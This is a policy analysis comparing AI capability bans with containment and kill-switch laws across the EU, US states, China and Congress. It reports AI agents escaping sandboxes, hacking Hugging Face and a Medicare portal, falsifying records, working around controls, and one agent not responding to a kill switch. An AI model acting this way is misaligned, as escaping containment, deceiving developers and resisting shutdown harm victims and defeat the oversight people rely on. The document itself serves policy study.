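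They found that these governments prohibit uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities. As a result, regulators usually cannot act until harm has occurred. Outside the European Union, none of these governments legally requires developers to test their models, and almost all the official testing bodies lack the power to act on what they find. A treaty banning a capability would therefore require most of these countries to create a new kind of law and a regulator able to enforce it.

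Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill many of these gaps, for example by setting up incident reporting, before anyone agrees on which capabilities to forbid. The paper also discusses the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that such countries cannot constrain American developers and should focus on how people use AI within their borders. The survey partly supports him, since these governments have mostly regulated use so far. But they have hardly tried acting together, so the survey does not show that they would fail if they did.

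### Where official talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. Neither government announced a limit on what AI systems may do. An incident channel could still help if an AI system broke out, because a government whose network is under attack would need to know quickly whether it faces a runaway agent or a deliberate act of war.

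The United Nations has concentrated on building shared knowledge. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, but neither can impose a ban. Both cover only non-military AI, which leaves out hacking agents that armed forces might build.

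## Requiring containment and shutdown instead of a ban

The main alternative to a capability ban is to allow models that can hack but regulate whoever holds them. The developer would have to keep the model inside its environment, monitor it, report failures and be able to switch it off. Europe and several American states have written some of these duties into law. Most of the duties apply only once a company puts a model on the market or somebody suffers serious harm, and many of the 2026 break-outs involved neither.

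### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act does not list breaking out of an environment, breaking into computers, self-copying or resisting shutdown among its prohibited practices, so a model with those skills is lawful in Europe. Article 5 forbids, among other things, harmful manipulation, scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping facial images to build recognition databases and inferring employees' emotions at work. From December 2, 2026, it also forbids systems that generate child abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

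The Act regulates such models through Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

- test the model, including by attacking it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

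The European Commission explains that developers must also notify it when they know they are developing such a model. None of these duties specifies how strong a sandbox must be.

A more detailed voluntary code of practice lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the four systemic risks that every signatory must examine. Signatories decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. This is close to a conditional capability ban, except that each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models exceed it. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused to in 2025,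 but Article 55 still binds it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Europe's response to the break-outs

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack 12 days before those powers began. Tech Policy Press reports that a trade body for small technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, so the reporting channel worked to that extent.

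The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one group of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. On November 6 the office put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, found its break-ins only by searching through old test runs. A reporting requirement therefore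 works only if companies must also monitor their agents.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Many lawyers doubt this. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which might support the Commission's position. But the Act defines such a test as one that tries out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

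Article 55 itself gives the Commission a better argument, because it mentions risks from development. The Commission could also focus on the other model in the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* identifies this as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun supplying to selected partners in June. Hardwareluxx reported no finding of a breach and no sanction, so no court has considered either argument.

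A smaller incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, exposed a different gap. OpenAI filed an EU incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says nobody has explained which obligation the report fell under. The code ties its deadlines to kinds of harm, and the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. Regulators would learn most from harmless break-outs, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed.

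### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a model once its developer starts training it, even if the developer never sells it. The strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. On paper, the law covers OpenAI's prototype more clearly than European law does.

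The incident rules are much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one event;
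- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last kind of reportable incident, which involves deception, could apply. OpenAI's agents did falsify parts of some records and work around controls. The law excludes deception in a test designed to produce it, but that exclusion may not cover ExploitGym, which was designed to produce hacking. OpenAI may therefore have had a duty to report the attack if the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

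Outsiders cannot easily find out whether it did report, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. California could also pursue a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the incidents, but did not say which states.

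New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to cover the summer's events. It resembles California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists a third state, Illinois, as having enacted safeguards; the relevant measure there is SB 315. Congress has repeatedly debated whether federal law should replace these state rules.

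### China's rules

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly regulate the content that services provide to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's prototype would be exempt.

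In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies revised the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework and added preventing loss of control to its principles. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report significant cyber incidents within an hour for critical infrastructure and within four hours for most others. If a Chinese AI agent took over its developer's own servers, the developer might have to report it under these rules, because they depend on what happens to a network, regardless of whether the attacker is a person or a program.

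### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress. It would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model running, cut off users and shut the model down. Developers would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, from slowing the model to switching it off, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the government would get no direct access to its servers. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

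The bill covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations at half the chip's top low-precision speed. Today, this is close to California's threshold. If rental prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied, even as the same amount of computing power produced more capable models.

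In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Ted Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the department must first determine that an incident has occurred, so a dangerous test result would not be enough. However, some of the listed incidents are early warnings, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with an instruction to shut down. Others require at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

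The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a model they offer to others, and OpenAI never offered its prototype. The department could fix that by rule, because the bill lets it update which companies and models are covered. But the department could not change the definition of an incident, which excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill requires a controlled environment for red-teaming but not for "other structured testing", so the exclusion might apply even if a lawyer argued that the red-teaming ended when the agents got out. Congress could fix this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

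The bill defines loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This may not cover the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because it was looking for data on medical spending, as someone had asked, and only its method was unintended. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, which might cover such a case if the operator had given a relevant instruction. A direct reference to unauthorised access would clearly cover it.

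Some other governments dislike the idea because they rely on American models and do not want Washington to be able to turn them off. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a report that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had asked diplomats to push back on such talk. The June order against Anthropic had already shown foreign customers that they could lose access overnight. Lieu argues that a dedicated law would be better than export controls, which he called awkward for this purpose, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*.

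### Bills on agent standards and testing

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler designed the Stop Rogue AI Act for organisations that have AI agents on their networks, and its measures don't depend on an incident occurring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it and cutting off its access, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*. Axios reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would press federal contractors to meet them.

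Better monitoring could help victims notice intruders. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered failed to notice them. Verified identities would help less, because an intruder has no reason to present a valid identity card. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it, but those agents used stolen credentials. The standards would still make honest agents easier to recognise, so security teams could concentrate on the rest.

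The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could not release a model unless they took part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test models with attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world and recommend ways to contain the models.

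However, the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had broken out of every sandbox in the government's tests, because the department would give it a report and recommendations but could not block the release. The sponsors designed the programme to gather evidence for a permanent law, which the department would have to propose within 360 days and which could include licensing or even nationalisation. The programme would mainly help a break-out ban by producing independent test results, which Congress would need before it could set a threshold.

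### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic proposed its own federal law in the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The law would require the largest developers to test for four dangers, including offensive hacking and loss of control, and to hire independent evaluators. They would also publish risk reports every six months, covering internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. The company listed several ways for a government to block a dangerous model but did not choose among them.

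The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

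The bill responds to risk, so it does not require anyone to have died first. But a judge would probably not have found an imminent billion-dollar danger in any of the 2026 incidents on the evidence available at the time. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. Requiring a judge's finding would protect developers from arbitrary orders such as the June letter that took Fable 5 offline without giving reasons. Anthropic received that letter, so it has an interest in the change, but that does not weaken the argument for due process.

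The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In its framework, Anthropic had accepted such an override only if federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft probably does not meet that standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), that bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

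### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Authority | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Maintain means of shutdown; report within 15 days | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None | Find, verify and control agents; voluntary for most | NIST writes standards | Announced in September |
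| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Join government testing before release | Energy Department tests but cannot refuse release | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Test, publish, hire evaluators, report | Commerce asks a judge to suspend the model | Private draft |

The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act said they introduced it on September 9, but a week later WLRN listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced. LegisLetter's page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as still in committee, with two cosponsors.

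The Kill Switch Act has the best-placed sponsor, Ted Lieu. Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats then elected Lieu as their caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. He wants to pass the bill before the outgoing Congress ends on January 3. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), so even a bill with some Republican support may need his agreement. Until Congress acts, federal oversight of models before release is largely voluntary. An executive order in June asked developers to let the government measure their models' hacking skill and to give it access up to 30 days before wider release, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office.

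### Restricted access for defenders

Developers can also limit the strongest hacking abilities to vetted customers. Customers prove who they are and what they defend, and the developer can then monitor their use and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 in roughly this way. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it has extended to European agencies and infrastructure operators, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*.

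The best public measure of the benefit comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In April 2026 it said that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 for an earlier release. The two searches probably differed in effort as well as in the model, so the counts allow only a rough comparison. Still, the fixes protect everyone who updates the browser, including people who would never qualify for access to Mythos Preview.

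Counting repaired flaws does not show how many attacks the repairs prevented, because attackers might never have found some of the flaws. Publishing a repair also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who is slow to update. A proper measure would compare break-ins at organisations with early access to those at similar organisations without it, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

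Vetting also takes time that a victim may not have. Commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests during the attack, and a restricted-access scheme would have helped only if the company had already joined. Small companies, hospitals and volunteer software maintainers are the least likely to join before an attack. Developers could approve them in advance, or run a staffed emergency line that can unlock a model for a verified victim within an hour.

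Restricting access does little to prevent break-outs. Developers and their contractors were running the models in the 2026 incidents, and any vetting scheme would have approved these people. Filters keep outsiders from using a dangerous ability, but developers normally remove the filters for testing, which is when these models broke out.

### Would a ban disarm defenders?

Supporters of containment argue that a ban would take away tools that defenders need, and Mozilla's results are their strongest evidence. But Mozilla needed a model that finds flaws, and Hugging Face needed one that would read an attacker's code and logs. Neither needed an agent that can carry out a whole intrusion alone. A ban on autonomous intrusion could leave both uses legal, as long as developers can build models that are good at finding flaws but poor at carrying out intrusions. Claude Opus 5's test results give some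 reason to think this is possible.

The objection is much stronger against ControlAI's draft British bill, which makes no exception for defence. Penetration testers would lose the most. They try to find out how far an intruder could get, and if their simulated attacks are weaker than real ones, a network may pass the test and still be breached.

Supporters of containment also object that a ban would forbid useful software skills. Even a ban limited to models that can carry out intrusions autonomously would have this effect if good programming models often have that ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest network suggests that at least one leading model already does, and customers who use such a model for ordinary programming would lose it.

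### Can containment hold?

Supporters of a ban reply that the 2026 sandboxes failed. "We got lucky this time," Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web after the Hugging Face attack. That is true of OpenAI's sandbox, but in most of the known incidents someone had left an internet connection open. The law could require a check from inside the sandbox, before every run, that nothing outside is reachable. This would take little effort and would probably have prevented those incidents.

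OpenAI's case supports the ban's advocates much better. Its engineers had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. After the company closed the holes it had found, the agents escaped again within a day of the restart. One case cannot establish how often this will happen. But in AISI's tests, newer models defeat barriers that stopped older ones, and a developer has to build its sandbox before it knows how skilled the next model will be.

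Containment works better in layers, for example by training models not to attack, enclosing them and stopping them quickly if they get out. The chance that one agent does harm is then:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{gets out} \mid \text{tries}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{gets out})$$

If each of these were 1%, the combined chance would be one in a million. But an agent skilled enough to beat a sandbox is probably also better than average at avoiding the monitor. If the last figure were 50%, the combined chance would be one in 20,000. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so at that rate OpenAI should expect at least one harmful break-out. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a developer should test its safeguards together, against the same model, instead of multiplying separate success rates.

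Many agents also cannot do their jobs inside a closed sandbox, because tasks such as booking travel or repairing a website require them to act on other people's computers. Containing these agents means limiting their permissions and monitoring what they do, and whether that works depends more on how inclined the model is to misbehave. The most worrying evidence of such an inclination is GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation, although OpenAI's usual filters were off.

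### Can a shutdown come in time?

A shutdown order prevents harm only if everyone involved acts faster than the agent:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

A shutdown order would have come long after the Hugging Face attack had done its damage, even if the government had decided instantly. The agents took control of several clusters within hours, and OpenAI discovered the intrusion only days later. The Kill Switch Act would then have given the company another 15 days to report it.

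OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found that its agents had taken over the package service. If a law had required OpenAI to report the takeover immediately and had let officials forbid a restart, the officials could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The Kill Switch Act would not have given them that power, because its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing. The claim that shutdown comes too late is therefore true of this bill, but not of every possible shutdown law.

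An automatic stop after an unauthorised connection would be faster still, because it would not wait for an official or even an employee. If OpenAI is right about how early its new monitoring would have raised an alarm, such a stop could have prevented the breach. It would require a working alarm and a switch the agent cannot access. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and had to be stopped by hand, but gives no source.

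A kill switch cannot shut down a copy of a model on someone else's computer, whether an agent stole its own parameters or the developer published them. A ban could not stop that copy either, but it could have prevented the model from being built.

### Combining the two approaches

The two approaches can work together, and some campaigners support both. ControlAI wants to ban AI systems that can break out of their environment, and it also publicly backs the Kill Switch Act. It can accept a shutdown requirement as a first step, because a developer that cannot switch off its model could hardly comply with a ban either.

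Smallpox is a precedent for combining a near-total ban with strict containment for the exceptions. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of the disease after the virus apparently escaped from a university laboratory in her building. Most laboratories that still held the virus then destroyed their stocks or gave them up. Today only two, in the United States and Russia, officially keep it, under World Health Organization inspection. AI is harder to restrict this way because many customers pay for hacking models, while few people ever needed live smallpox virus.

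A combined AI law could require containment, monitoring and reporting from every frontier developer, with no exception for tests. If a model's measured ability to break into computer systems on its own exceeded a set level, the developer could keep or run it only with a licence and in an approved environment, where vetted defenders could use it. The law could also forbid publishing such a model's parameters, because a developer cannot contain copies that others have downloaded.

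The approaches differ on whether a developer can cite its precautions as a defence. Under a containment law, a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would have a good defence to most charges. ControlAI's draft bill would not allow that defence for reckless training, on the view that nobody can safely contain a superintelligence. That view may be right about superintelligence, but it is less convincing for a model that is merely good at breaking into poorly defended companies, because a strong sandbox and a fast automatic stop do reduce the danger. Legislators could therefore accept good containment as a defence only for models below a certain level of skill, but they would need tests good enough to show which models qualify.
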